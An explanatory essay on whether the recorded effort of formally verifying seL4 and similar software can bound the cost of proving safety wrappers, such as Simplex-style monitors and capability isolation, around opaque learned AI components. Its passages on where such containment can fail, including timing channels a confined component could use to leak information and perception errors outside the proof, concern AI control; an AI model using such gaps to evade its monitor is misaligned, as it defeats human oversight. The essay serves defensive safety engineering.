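# Whether the measured cost of proving software such as seL4 correct can bound the cost of proving safety wrappers around learned AI components

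## What is counted when software is proved, and what a safety wrapper contains

Formal verification uses a mathematical proof that a computer can check to show that a program behaves as specified for every possible input, not just the inputs somebody thought to test. Engineers have mostly used it for small, critical programs because it takes so much work. Two well-known successes are seL4, a small operating-system kernel (the core program that controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart), and CompCert, a compiler. Their developers recorded how much proof they wrote and how long it took.

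Nobody knows how to prove much about a large neural network, because its behaviour comes from training and no one can read it as a program. Some proposals for safe AI would leave such a learned component unexplained and prove only the ordinary software around it, a wrapper that limits what the component's outputs can cause. The records from those earlier projects might help us estimate the effort this would take, if only the wrapper needs a proof and it is about as large as programs that people have already proved. Both conditions are open to doubt. The effort needed for a proof is also changing. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported that AI models can now write proofs of a kind that used to take experts years.

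### A sorting function and its specification

A specification is a precise mathematical statement of what a program must do or must never do. *L4.Verified*, an account by Trustworthy Systems, the research group that proved seL4, compares it to a contract in which the customer writes down exactly what the software has to do and the developers prove that it does. The customer may still have written something they did not mean, or forgotten something they needed.

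This happens easily, even with a program that only sorts a list of numbers. The example comes from Microkerneldude's *Benchmarking Crimes Meet Formal Verification* (2025), a post by the operating-systems researcher Gernot Heiser, who blogs under that name. Call the input list A and the output list R. The contract might contain these conditions:

1. R is a list of whole numbers.
2. R is as long as A.
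3. R is in order, so that no number is larger than the one after it.
4. Every number in R occurs somewhere in A.
5. Every number occurs exactly as many times in R as in A.

Conditions 1 to 3 are far too weak to define sorting, though they look like a definition. A function that returns 0, 1, 2 for every list of three numbers satisfies all of them. Condition 4 rules out that function but allows one that turns 1, 0, 1 into 0, 0, 1. Condition 5 rules out that one too. A program has functional correctness if it does exactly what its full specification requires for every input.

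Insertion sort takes the first number off the list, sorts the rest, and puts the number back where it belongs. In Software Foundations' *Insertion Sort*, a chapter of an online textbook, the program takes about ten lines. To prove condition 3, the student first shows that inserting a number into an ordered list leaves the list in order, and then applies that fact once for each number in the input. This argument doesn't address which numbers are in the list, so condition 5 needs a second proof that insertion neither loses nor duplicates anything, which is also applied once for each number. Adding condition 5 therefore makes the proof longer without changing the program.

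How the program works inside also affects the proof. A version that sorts numbers in place, in a fixed row of memory cells, has to shift some of them to make room. Given 2, 5, 3, the program sets the 3 aside and copies the 5 one place to the right, so the row briefly holds 2, 5, 5. Condition 5 is then false until the 3 goes back in. The proof needs an invariant, a statement that holds at the start and after every step, so "the row holds the original numbers" cannot be used. In *Insertion sort (arrays)*, Filliâtre uses a less direct invariant: if the program put the missing number back now, the row would hold the original numbers. He remarks that this makes insertion sort harder to verify than some faster algorithms.

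The amount of proof needed can vary a good deal even when the program and the meaning of its specification are fixed, because the wording of the specification also matters. For example, "in order" can be defined by comparing neighbours in a list or by comparing every pair of positions. The two definitions are logically equivalent, but Software Foundations warns students that the proof from the second is much harder, and advises them to prove the first and then show that the second follows.

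### Who finds the proof, and what stays on trust

A proof assistant, such as Isabelle, Rocq (formerly Coq) or Lean, is a program that checks every step of a proof written by a person or an AI. The proof must include even the obvious steps that mathematicians skip when writing for each other, which is much of why these proofs run so long. With an automated solver, the programmer supplies the specification and some hints, typically invariants like the one above, and the solver tries to find the rest of the proof.

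When solvers work, proofs take little human effort. In April 2025, Heiser wrote on his Microkerneldude blog that solvers could handle only fairly simple specifications and had almost no chance of proving something as complex as seL4 any time soon. Later that year, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) presented Atmosphere, a kernel of about 6,000 lines. They had proved it functionally correct with a solver-based tool in 1.5 person-years, and a laptop can recheck the whole proof in under 20 seconds. It is debatable whether Atmosphere is as complex as seL4, and Heiser had also complained that kernels billed as similar to seL4 always simplify something, but his pessimism about solvers looks overdone.

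Either way, the proof depends on a trusted base, which is everything outside the proof that must be right for it to mean anything: the specification, the mathematical model of the hardware, and the proof checker. *What the Proofs Assume* lists such assumptions for seL4, including hand-written low-level code, the start-up code, and devices that can write to memory without going through the processor. The seL4 team also assumes that the checker works, but keeps this assumption apart from the list and thinks it very unlikely to be false. Checking a proof is easy for a computer, and the team advises anyone who doubts the result to look at the assumptions first. For example, a sorting function could be flawlessly proved to meet conditions 1 to 3 and still be useless.

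### Units of cost

Lines of proof are the easiest thing to count, and people usually divide them by lines of program to get a proof-to-code ratio. For Atmosphere it is 3.32. Microkerneldude calls this ratio meaningless, and the sorting example supports him, since the same ten lines of program get a different ratio for each specification. He would rather look at the size of the specification, which leads to a proof-to-specification ratio. That is better, but the strongest contract for sorting can be shorter than a weak one, because condition 5 makes conditions 2 and 4 redundant. The textbook fits the strongest contract on one line because a library already defines what it means for two lists to hold the same numbers. Line counts are also not comparable between solvers and proof assistants, because lines written for a solver are hints, while lines written for a proof assistant are the argument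 itself.

Person-years measure labour, which is closer to what a planner wants to know, but it is hard to decide whose labour to include. Totals for seL4 range from 11 person-years, Microkerneldude's figure for verifying the kernel itself, to 25, the Trustworthy Systems figure for design, documentation, programming and proof together. Dollar figures usually come from multiplying person-years by a salary, so they have the same ambiguity and also depend on wages in a particular place and decade. However, they make it possible to compare the cost of people and machines.

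When machines write proofs, the natural unit of work is the token, a small piece of text, often part of a word, that AI models process and their makers bill for. The largest example so far is a mathematical proof. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* describes how a team of AI agents wrote a complete Lean proof of the theorem in 11 days, using about six billion output tokens. The agents used an internal model roughly comparable to Claude Fable 5.1. At the $50 per million output tokens that Anthropic charges for Fable 5.1, the output would cost about $300,000. That excludes the text the agents read, which Anthropic bills separately, and the work of the researchers who built the agents' platform.

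The proof came to 13 million lines, so each line cost a little over two cents. That low cost is a reason to be wary of applying line counts from older projects. When people write proofs by hand, each line takes a fairly steady amount of effort, so length is a rough guide to cost. An AI can produce lines for almost nothing, and about 7 percent of the substantive lines in this proof came from failed early attempts.

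### The parts of a wrapper

In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona passed out in a hard turn, and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An onboard system detected that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, rolled the wings level and pulled up. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the episode to introduce run-time assurance, the practice of checking a controller's commands while the system runs and overriding the dangerous ones. The onboard system needed no model of the pilot's thinking. If a neural network replaced the pilot, the same arrangement would be a wrapper around a learned component.

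A wrapper first needs isolation, so that the learned component cannot bypass or alter the checks. The idea goes back to Anderson (1972), *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, a report for the US Air Force on keeping malicious users away from secrets on shared computers. It required a checking mechanism that nobody can tamper with, that the system always invokes, and that is small enough to analyse completely. Anderson's panel judged a commercial operating system of the day by this standard. The hardware confined each user's program to its own memory, but it suspended the confinement whenever the operating system acted on the program's behalf, so the check did not always happen. The operating system was also far too big to analyse, at 200,000 to 300,000 instructions. The US government's catalogue of security controls still has an entry, reproduced in CSF Tools' *AC-25*, that requires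 the same properties in similar wording. An operating-system kernel such as seL4 is one way to supply the isolation, which is partly why its cost is relevant here.

Inside that boundary are a monitor, which accepts or rejects each proposed output, and a fallback, the simple action the system takes after a rejection. Control engineers call this design the Simplex architecture. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues, 2026) describes it as separating capability from authority. The learned component can be as capable as its designers want, but it acts only when the monitor allows it. The monitor can block or adjust a single action, or hand over control entirely to something like an emergency brake.

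Hobbs and colleagues give an example small enough to prove on paper, a car driving straight at a wall. Let *d* be the distance to the wall in metres and *v* the speed towards it in metres per second, and suppose that full braking removes one metre per second of speed every second. Stopping then takes *v*²/2 metres. A car doing 4 metres per second needs 8 metres, so at 5 metres from the wall it has not hit anything yet and is certain to. The monitor must therefore check more than whether a collision has happened. It has to keep this inequality true:

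*d* ≥ *v*²/2

Before each step, the monitor works out where the proposed action would leave the car. If the inequality would still hold, the monitor allows the action. Otherwise the car brakes fully. Under full braking, *d* and *v*²/2 shrink at the same rate, so the inequality stays true until the car stops. The inequality is therefore an invariant, and a car that starts out satisfying it never reaches the wall.

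In this argument, the learned component is only the source of a proposed action, and the argument holds whatever the proposal is. For a wrapper, "opaque" means that the proof uses no fact about how the network arrives at its outputs, even if its weights are public and its makers have tested it for years. The proof has to cover the worst output the network could produce. Hobbs and colleagues therefore state outright that proving safety gets no harder as the main controller grows more complex, and that nobody has to redo the proof when the controller changes, which is the strongest claim in favour of wrappers. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) treat the fallback as opaque too, replacing the advance proof of its safety with checks made while the system runs.

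The claim seems right, but the difficulty now lies in the assumptions about the surroundings. On a wet road, braking is weaker than the proof assumes, so the guarantee no longer holds. The monitor also needs a value for *d*. If a camera and a neural network estimate that distance, the trusted base again includes a learned component, which the wrapper was supposed to keep out. Zheng and colleagues give the case of a perception system that leaves a pedestrian out of its world model, the description of the surroundings that the software reasons about. Every later deduction can follow correctly from that model and still be wrong about the actual street.

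More complex surroundings also require a bigger wrapper. One inequality is enough for a car approaching a wall, but steering, other traffic and uncertain brakes call for a new invariant. Hobbs and colleagues report that the methods for finding one do not scale well to complex systems and often rule out much that is safe. Instead, the monitor usually simulates the fallback a few seconds ahead, though the prediction gets less reliable the further ahead it goes. The fallback has to suit the machine, since a car can stop but an aeroplane has to circle. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) points out that engineers must design the switching rule afresh for each use.

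### Three senses of "bound"

To ask whether old costs bound new ones is to ask one of three things, and the evidence needed is different for each.

An upper limit on the cost of a proof is an amount that the cost will not exceed. A finished project gives an upper limit for repeating the same work, since a team with the same skills and tools could prove the same program against the same specification for what the first team spent. That limit does not apply to a different program, or to the same program with a stronger specification.

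A lower limit is a claim that a proof cannot cost less than a certain amount. Past spending is poor evidence for such a limit, because the first team may have taken a slow route or built tools that later teams can use for free. Cheap AI labour makes this evidence even weaker. Establishing a lower limit would require showing that every way of finding the proof costs at least that much.

An estimate is a forecast from similar past projects, with some margin of error. It is the most modest of the three claims and probably the one a planner would use. *Provably Trustworthy Systems* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2017), a paper from the seL4 group, treats estimating verification effort as part of an engineering discipline for proofs, much as builders estimate from earlier buildings. But builders have thousands of earlier buildings to compare, while the table in Microkerneldude's post has six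 systems, which he considers too few to rely on. The table also lists only finished proofs. Teams that abandon a proof rarely publish their total effort, so an estimate from the published record is likely to be too low.

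## seL4: what the proof of a small operating-system kernel cost

In 2009, when the seL4 team finished the first proof, it published figures for the effort involved. It did so again in 2014, after adding several more proofs. The kernel has kept changing since then, so there are also figures for the effort of keeping a proof up to date.

A kernel can stop an ordinary program that goes wrong, but the kernel itself runs in the processor's privileged mode, so a bug in it can damage anything on the machine. seL4 is a microkernel: its designers moved as much as they could out of the privileged part, and even device drivers run as ordinary programs. The kernel still manages memory, passes messages between programs, and chooses which program runs next. In 2009 it had 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof Statistics*.

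A program on seL4 can affect only the things for which it holds a capability. A capability is a pointer to an object, such as a page of memory or a message channel, with a set of rights attached. Programs can call the kernel in six ways. Five require a capability, and the sixth only gives up the processor. A wrapper could keep a learned component from accessing its monitor's memory by never giving the component a capability to it.

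### From the abstract specification to machine code

*Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes the seL4 kernel at four levels of detail and links them by proof. The levels differ, for example, in how they describe scheduling, the choice of which program runs next.

The abstract specification states what the kernel does but not how. For example, it lets the scheduler pick any program that is ready to run, or leave the processor idle. The executable specification adds the method, which for the scheduler is a search through queues from the highest priority down. The developers wrote this level as a working prototype in the programming language Haskell so that they could try out the design early. A tool then translated it into Isabelle. They wrote the C code by hand, using pointers and tightly packed data to make it fast. The lowest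 level is the machine code compiled from the C.

The proofs between levels show refinement, which means that the lower level does only what the higher level allows. A scheduler that always picks the highest-priority program refines one that may pick any ready program. To prove refinement, the team defined a relation R between the states of two levels. R might, for example, match a set of programs at one level with the queue that stores them at the next. They then showed that if R holds and the lower level takes a step, the higher level can take a corresponding step after which R still holds. Since R holds at the start, every sequence of steps at the lower level has a matching sequence at the higher level. The C code refines the executable specification, which refines the abstract one. Refinement is transitive, so the C code does only what the abstract specification allows.

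In 2009 the proof still assumed that the compiler was correct. Heiser (2026) describes that compiler, GCC, as hundreds of thousands of lines long and probably buggy, and adds that C is ambiguous enough that the compiler may give code a different meaning from the one assumed in the proof. The team later removed this assumption with a tool that translates the compiled program into logic, one function at a time. Automated solvers then compare each function with its C original. At first the comparison worked fully only with a compiler setting that typically made the kernel 15 to 25 percent slower. At the usual setting, it succeeded for 214 of 266 functions.

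### Why global invariants took most of the work

seL4 keeps programs that are ready to run in linked lists, in which each entry points to the next one and back to the previous one. One invariant is that these links always agree. Only a few functions edit the lists, and checking those is not hard. But the rest of the kernel also writes to memory through pointers, and any of those writes could damage a list by accident. The team had to show that none of them does. They proved more than 150 invariants, most of them interrelated, and had to check each one against the whole kernel.

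Deleting objects was among the hardest cases. Before seL4 reuses a block of memory, no capability anywhere may still point to an object inside it. Searching the whole machine for such capabilities would be slow. Instead, the kernel records in a tree which capability came from which, and checks only whether the capability for the block has any children. In the C code this is a simple pointer comparison. To show that the comparison is enough, the team needed several facts about the entire system:

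1. Every object in use has at least one capability pointing to it.
2. Any capability that points into the block is a descendant, in the tree, of the block's own capability.
3. If one object refers to another, the second object holds information that leads back to the first.

If the block's capability has no children, then by fact 2 no capability points into the block, and by fact 1 nothing in it is in use. Fact 3 rules out forgotten references from elsewhere. Relying on these facts keeps the check fast, but the team had to prove that every kernel operation, including deletion itself, keeps them true, which made the proof long.

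According to Klein and colleagues, linking the two specifications took 8 person-years, and 80 percent of that effort, or about 6.4 person-years, went into invariants. That is more than half of the 11 person-years spent on proofs about seL4 itself. Linking the C code to the executable specification took only about 3 person-years, largely because it needed almost no new invariants.

The designers had already made concessions to keep this manageable. Most kernel calls check all their arguments before they change anything, so a failed call has nothing to undo. The kernel also handles interrupts only at a few chosen points, so other work rarely starts while an invariant is temporarily false.

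Dividing a program into independent modules would normally also help, but according to Microkerneldude it probably wouldn't have made seL4 cheaper, because almost everything in the kernel is connected to everything else.

A wrapper might be less tangled than a kernel. In *From a Verified Kernel Towards Verified Systems*, Klein expects programs that run on top of a kernel to be much better targets for proof. Microkerneldude's post *Verified software can (and will) be cheaper than buggy stuff* (2016) provides a little evidence for this from a file system called BilbyFS. The group proved two of its operations correct, 500 lines of code in total, with 7,500 lines of proof. This took 0.6 person-years per thousand lines, compared with 1.4 for seL4. Part of the reduction came from a special programming language whose compiler produces both C code and a proof about that code. The post includes a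 warning against reading much into such small pieces of code.

### The cost of the first proof, and of those that followed

The table gives the effort Klein and colleagues report. They counted the work on integrity, confidentiality, the fast message path and system set-up week by week. The other figures are rough estimates, which they describe as conservative.

| Work | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Designing and writing the kernel | 2.2 |
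| Reusable tools, libraries and frameworks | 9 |
| Writing the specifications | 0.5 |
| Proof linking the executable specification to the abstract one | 8 |
| Proof linking the C code to the executable specification | 3 |
| *Total for the 2009 result* | *22.7* |
| Proof of a faster path for common messages | 0.4 |
| Integrity and authority confinement | 0.6 |
| Confidentiality | 3.4 |
| Proof about the machine code | 2 |
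| Specification for setting up systems, with its proof | 2 |
| *Total by 2014* | *about 31* |

The proof of seL4 itself took about 11 person-years and 165,000 hand-written lines, and it covered 7,500 lines of C. The 2009 result is often summarised as 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof for 8,700 lines of C. About 9 of those 20 person-years went into tools and libraries that later projects could reuse. Klein (2009), the original account, lists 110,000 lines for the proof between the specifications and 55,000 for the proof about the C code. The rest of the 200,000 lines consists of frameworks, libraries and proofs that a tool generated, although the Trustworthy Systems statistics page describes all 200,000 as manually written. The 8,700 lines of C include about 1,200 lines of boot code, which the proof does not cover.

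A program's verification burden is the effort of proving it correct divided by the effort of writing it. For seL4 the burden was about 5, or about 9 including the tools. The team forecast that proving a second, similar kernel with the same methods would take it 6 person-years, or 8 including writing the kernel, which would bring the burden below 3. Klein's *From a Verified Kernel* gives a slightly more cautious estimate of 8 to 10 person-years, which assumes that the same people do the work.

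Klein and colleagues also say that verified software takes only about twice as much effort as ordinary software. They compare the forecast of 8 person-years with the 4 that a standard estimating tool predicts for a conventional program of this size. The forecast is nearly four times the 2.2 person-years that seL4 actually took to build, not counting the proof. But another team needed about 6 person-years to build Pistachio, an earlier kernel of the same family, with no proof. The factor of two is defensible, but it depends heavily on which ordinary kernel is used for comparison.

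Klein and colleagues also mention two unfinished proofs. In the 1970s, a team working on UCLA Secure Unix spent 5 person-years and completed 90 percent of its specification but only 20 percent of its code proofs. The team also found that invariants dominated the work. Later, the Verisoft XT project set out to prove the correctness of Microsoft's Hyper-V, a program that runs several operating systems on one machine, but proved a small idealised version instead.

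### Dollars per line, and conventional certification

Klein and colleagues estimated in 2014 that the 22.7 person-years of work cost $362 per line of C, and that repeating it would cost $127 per line. The 2016 post puts the cost at less than $400 per line and says this excludes the one-off investment in tools, but the 2014 figure of $362 includes that investment.

Klein's *From a Verified Kernel* puts the cost of the same project at $700 per line, compared with $362 in the 2014 paper. Klein's count of 25 person-years includes exploratory work and models that the team later dropped, but this explains little of the difference. Judging from the totals, Klein assumed about $240,000 per person-year and the 2014 paper about $140,000. Most of the difference therefore comes from pricing the same labour differently, so the person-years are safer to reuse than the dollars.

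The cost of seL4 is usually compared with that of certification under the Common Criteria, an international scheme for certifying the security of products. An industry rule of thumb for EAL6, the second-highest level, was $1,000 per line of code. (Klein's 2009 paper gives $10,000, a typo that the 2014 paper corrects.) Green Hills, which makes a high-assurance kernel, gave a similar figure for designing, building and certifying its kernel. At $362 per line, seL4 looks cheap, and its proof is stronger in one respect, since even EAL7, the highest level, does not require a formal link between the code and the design.

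Klein concedes that the comparison is not entirely fair, because the Common Criteria mostly concern security rather than functional correctness, and certification involves more than verification. The $1,000, for example, includes an independent evaluator's work, which the $362 leaves out. Klein replies that proving functional correctness is no easier than proving one particular security property, and that verification is the most expensive part of certification. This seems enough to show that proof can compete on cost when a customer already demands high assurance, but we can infer little from it about the much larger market where nobody pays for assurance.

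### Why the safety properties came cheaply

Even with functional correctness proved, a reader of the 4,900-line abstract specification may be unable to tell whether seL4 is secure, so the team also proved specific security properties. These refer to a policy, a diagram that groups the programs and objects on a machine and shows what rights each group has over the others. Authority confinement means that no program can gain rights beyond those in the policy. Integrity means that a program's call to the kernel changes only what the policy allows that program to change.

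The two proofs together took 7.4 person-months of work over four months and ran to 10,500 lines. The effort and the line count were each about 6 percent of what the kernel's functional correctness proof had needed. Refinement kept the effort low because the C code does only what the abstract specification allows. The team could therefore prove that the specification preserves integrity, and the result also held for the code, without any reasoning about pointers or packed data. Many of the facts they needed were invariants they had already proved.

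Proving the two properties took 7.4 person-months, which is encouraging for wrappers because they may need only a few properties of this kind, such as that the learned component cannot write to the monitor's memory. But the team had already spent 11 person-years proving functional correctness. Klein and colleagues estimate that proving the same two properties directly on the source code would have taken about ten times as long, or roughly 6 person-years. This is probably because a single stray write anywhere in the kernel could break integrity, so a direct proof would have needed many of the same invariants as the functional correctness proof.

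A wrapper that runs on seL4 can use the finished proofs, so isolation takes little extra proof effort. The monitor's own code has no such proof. Its developers could prove full functional correctness first, which would make the safety properties easier to prove, or they could prove only the safety properties. For a small monitor with little shared state, proving only the safety properties may still take less work overall.

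Some properties are also much harder to prove than others. Proving confidentiality, which means that no program can learn information without permission, took 40.7 person-months over 21 months. Integrity is about what changes in a single step, but proving confidentiality requires comparing two runs that differ only in a secret held by one program, and showing that another program cannot tell them apart.

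Confidentiality also does not carry over automatically from the specification to the code. If the specification lets the kernel choose 0 or 1 for a variable that A can read, code that chooses according to B's secret obeys the specification but leaks the secret. The team had to remove such free choices from the abstract specification and then repair the correctness proof, which took 18.5 of the 40.7 person-months. Proving that a learned component cannot alter something may therefore take far less effort than proving that it cannot find something out.

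### What it costs to change proved code

Any change to seL4 can break part of the proof. A small local optimisation took a day to write, and restoring the proof took another two or three days. A new call that combined several existing ones also took a day to write, and less than a quarter of a person-month to prove.

Changes that affected many invariants took far more proof effort. For example, the developers added reply capabilities, which disappear after a program uses them to answer a message. This changed less than 5 percent of the code, but it broke a number of invariants because the kernel now created and deleted capabilities in new places. Restoring the proof took about a person-year. Adding interrupts, memory page tables and address spaces was a much larger change, which took several person-months to build and another 1.5 to 2 person-years to re-establish the proof.

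Some further proof work arose from requirements that the original proof did not address. Functional correctness shows that every kernel call finishes, but not how soon, which would matter to a wrapper whose fallback is an emergency brake. When the team first analysed seL4's worst-case delays, it found some of around one second. It reduced them partly by redesigning the scheduler, which added a global invariant and took 9 person-months to prove. With this and other changes, some of which the team had not yet proved in 2014, the longest wait before seL4 responds to an interrupt was provably under half a millisecond on the test board.

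Extending the proof to new hardware has been slow in some ways, but in others it now takes very little work. Moving to another circuit board with the same kind of processor used to require a proof expert even when little had changed, because the proofs depended on details such as memory addresses. Klein's abstract in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2025 Abstracts* (2025) describes how Proofcraft, a company founded by the leaders of the seL4 verification, made the proofs more general. Within a year, the share of supported Arm boards with a verified kernel rose from 13 to 90 percent, and one new board needed no proof work.

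Extending the proofs to a new processor architecture is a bigger job. Andronick (2022), in *The seL4 Verification Journey*, wrote that proofs for AArch64, the 64-bit Arm architecture, were just starting. Proofcraft finished the functional correctness proof in April 2024, the integrity proof in April 2025 and, as Proofcraft (2026) announced, the confidentiality proof in August 2026, about four years after the work began. Going from integrity to confidentiality took 16 months, compared with about five months on the RISC-V architecture, according to Trustworthy Systems' *Proof that seL4 enforces confidentiality established for RISC-V* (2021). One reason may be that, as Barry (2026) describes, the AArch64 proofs had to cover virtual processors and floating-point units, whose data can stay in physical registers when the kernel switches from one program to another. Proofcraft needed new proof techniques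 to show that no data leaks through those registers.

In June 2026 Proofcraft also completed the functional correctness proof of the MCS version of seL4 on RISC-V. MCS stands for mixed-criticality systems, in which vital and less important software share a processor, as in a car. Proofcraft describes MCS as the largest new feature of seL4 and says the proof was years in the making. Its announcements give dates but no person-years, and the dates are a poor guide to effort because the company worked on several seL4 projects at once.

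The seL4 proof has grown much larger. Klein and colleagues counted 480,000 lines of proof and specification in 2014, and the seL4 Foundation's *Fact Sheet* now gives 1.3 million lines of proof, while the verified code is still about 10,000 lines. That is more than 100 lines of proof per line of code, mostly because the proofs now cover many properties and several processors. A wrapper that needs one processor and few properties should not require such a high ratio.

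### Confining a program without knowing what it does

The proof of seL4 assumes that a program running on the kernel may at any moment change any memory it has access to, in any way, and may make any call to the kernel. The proof contains no other description of these programs, so everything the team proved holds for correct, buggy and malicious programs alike. The safety argument for the car approaching a wall likewise covered every action that the controller could propose.

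Klein's *From a Verified Kernel* gives the example of a device that connects one terminal to either of two secret networks but must never let information pass between them. The routing software is a complete copy of Linux, about a million lines long, which was too large to prove correct at the time, so the design treats it as hostile. A small manager program gives Linux access to one network only. When the user switches networks, the manager destroys that copy of Linux, wipes everything it could have written to, and starts a fresh copy with access to the other network, so no copy ever has access to both networks, whatever its code does.

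The manager is about 2,000 lines of C and is the only program above the kernel that has to be trusted. A learned component could replace Linux, and a monitor could replace the manager. Someone would still have to prove the argument's assumptions about those 2,000 lines, and Klein's cost figures for seL4 do not include that work.

The guarantee also depends on the system handing out capabilities correctly when it starts. The team designed a program to do this from a description of the intended arrangement. By 2014 they had proved the program's design correct, but not its C code.

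The proofs also assume that the hardware works as described and that the kernel manages the processor's caches correctly. Trustworthy Systems acknowledges that the confidentiality proof does not cover timing channels, in which one program learns a secret from how long something takes. A learned component running on seL4 could conceivably leak information this way without contradicting any of the proved theorems.

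The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Proofs* reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code in more than 15 years. In the same period, developers found small defects in every kind of code that the proofs leave out, including the start-up code, and in assumptions about the hardware and the compiler. The Foundation's *seL4 News* announced version 17.0.0, which included security fixes, after an audit of these parts, and thanked Anthropic for reporting some of the problems.

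No kernel proof can show that a learned component's commands are safe. If the component has permission to send steering commands, seL4 will deliver all of them, including one that steers the car into a wall. seL4 can guarantee that the commands go only to the monitor and that the component cannot tamper with the monitor's memory. Whether the monitor rejects the bad command depends on the monitor's own code and on a specification of which commands are bad.

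## Studies of whether proof size and effort can be predicted

The seL4 group kept its specifications, code and proofs under version control. Between 2012 and 2015, it searched this history for anything that could have predicted the cost. Klein and colleagues explained in 2017 that a company cannot quote a price for a proof or commit to a delivery date without a way to estimate the work in advance.

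### Specification size, code size and labour

A useful forecast has to start from something that exists early in a project. Managers of ordinary software projects sometimes count function points from a program's requirements to measure how much the program has to do. Staples, Kolanski and colleagues (2013), in *Formal specifications better than function points for code sizing*, tried an international standard version of this measure on seL4. The kernel had no requirements document, so they counted from the user manual. For each operation the kernel offers to programs, they then counted the lines it uses in the two specifications and in the C code.

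Function points had a correlation of only 0.19 with lines of C, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one, and a correlation that weak could easily be due to chance. Lines of specification predicted code size far better, with correlations of 0.92 for the abstract specification and 0.95 for the executable one. One likely reason function points did worse is that they were counted from a manual, which describes what an operation does for its user. A manual can describe the deletion of an object in one sentence, however much bookkeeping the kernel has to do.

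Since specification and code grow together, a team could base its estimate on whichever it writes first. But this evidence comes from a single kernel and concerns specifications of everything a program does. A safety property such as integrity takes much less text to describe, so we should not expect its description to grow with the code.

*Productivity for proof engineering* (Staples, Jeffery and colleagues, 2014) compared the person-weeks spent on six proofs and three specifications connected with seL4 with the number of lines each produced. Effort grew in proportion to size, and a straight line accounted for 91 percent of the variation in effort (R² = 0.91). The paper also compared effort with the total lines changed, including lines later replaced, in 24 contributions by individual people. The fit was about as good (R² = 0.93). The number of lines per person-week differed a lot between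 the two analyses, which makes sense because the changes made along the way add up to more than the finished text.

The seL4 proof rates, calculated from the figures in the previous section, are similarly steady. They are about 14,000 lines of proof per person-year for the proof between the two specifications, 18,000 for the proof about the C code, and 17,000 for the proofs of integrity and authority confinement. In a mailing-list message, *seL4 kernel is formally verified*, Heiser (2009) described a proof's size as "only a measure of the amount of effort it took".

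This makes it easy to convert lines of proof into labour, at least for experts from one group using one proof assistant. It doesn't help much with forecasting, because nobody knows how long a proof will be until it is finished. AI-written proofs, whose effort we can measure in tokens, may follow a different pattern.

### Proof size and the square of the statement

In *Empirical study towards a leading indicator for cost of formal software verification*, Matichuk, Murray and colleagues (2015) examined 15,018 lemmas, the intermediate facts that people prove on the way to a final theorem. The proofs of these lemmas total about 215,000 lines and come from six Isabelle projects. Four of the projects were parts of the seL4 proof. The other two came from the Archive of Formal Proofs, a public library: JinjaThreads, which concerns a Java-like language and its compiler, and a proof that several logic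 solvers are correct.

The researchers measured the size of a lemma's statement by counting the distinct definitions it depends on, directly or indirectly, each counted once. They did not count words or symbols because a short statement such as "Every kernel call preserves the invariants" can refer to the whole kernel. By their measure, the final theorem about seL4's invariants has a size of 1,292. A lemma's proof size is the length of its own proof plus the proofs of all the lemmas it depends on within the same project, so a three-line corollary of a hard theorem still has a large proof size.

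In most of the projects, proof size grew roughly with the square of statement size, but the fit varied, with R² from 0.15 to 0.85. The fit was worst for the confidentiality proof. In *Automation for Proof Engineering*, Matichuk (2018) traces the problem to lemmas that mention the entire abstract specification but state something much more general. An extreme example would be "the specification either has this property or does not", which includes more than a thousand definitions that the proof never uses. Matichuk and colleagues therefore calculated an idealised statement size that leaves out unused definitions, which raised R² to between 0.69 and 0.94.

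For the seL4 invariants, the fitted curve for a statement of idealised size *s* is

lines of proof ≈ 0.043*s*² − 4.4*s* + 100

Doubling *s* from 475 to 950 raises the result from about 7,800 lines to 35,000, a factor of about four and a half. Matichuk also tried straight lines and exponential curves, which fitted badly, and cubic curves, which fitted barely better than the quadratic curve. He explains that a team checking *n* properties against *k* lines of code needs about *n* × *k* lines of proof. Larger systems tend to have more of both, so the product grows quadratically. seL4, with more than 150 global invariants, fits this description well. Matichuk warns that a program of 100,000 lines, about ten times as long as seL4, could need tens of millions of lines of proof.

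A planner mostly cares about the final theorem, since its proof size is close to that of the whole project. For each final theorem, the table compares the actual proof size with the size calculated from its idealised statement size, using the curve fitted to that same project.

| Project | Lemmas | R², raw size | R², idealised size | Final theorem, actual lines | Final theorem, lines from the curve |
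|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| seL4 invariants | 2,790 | 0.85 | 0.94 | 32,214 | 34,900 |
| seL4, between specifications | 4,143 | 0.72 | 0.80 | 67,856 | 57,100 |
| seL4 integrity | 724 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 8,116 | 6,100 |
| seL4 confidentiality | 1,665 | 0.15 | 0.73 | 19,579 | 9,200 |
| JinjaThreads | 5,215 | 0.46 | 0.69 | 39,821 | 16,900 |
| Logic solvers | 481 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 21,788 | 9,200 |

For three of the six projects, the curve gives less than half the true figure, even though it was fitted to data that included those figures, which would not be available for a real forecast.

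It also could not use the idealised size, which nobody can calculate until the proof is finished. Klein and colleagues reply that an experienced engineer could exclude the obviously irrelevant definitions in advance. That is plausible, but they don't report trying it. The raw size can be calculated once the definitions are written, but some may not be written until late. The theorem about seL4's invariants includes the invariants in its statement, and the team discovered many of them during the proof.

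The curve also differs from project to project. The coefficient of *s*² is 0.006 for seL4's integrity proof and 4.1 for the logic solvers, almost 700 times as large. In *Mining the Archive of Formal Proofs*, Blanchette, Haslbeck and colleagues repeated the analysis on the whole archive, which then held 215 articles. About half had an R² below 0.5 or too few lemmas to fit a curve. Fifty had an R² above 0.7, and the best fits among them were mainly for articles about software, which supports the idea that quadratic growth is typical of software proofs. But even among the good fits, the coefficient ranged from 0.07 to 21. They concluded that statement size alone cannot predict proof size.

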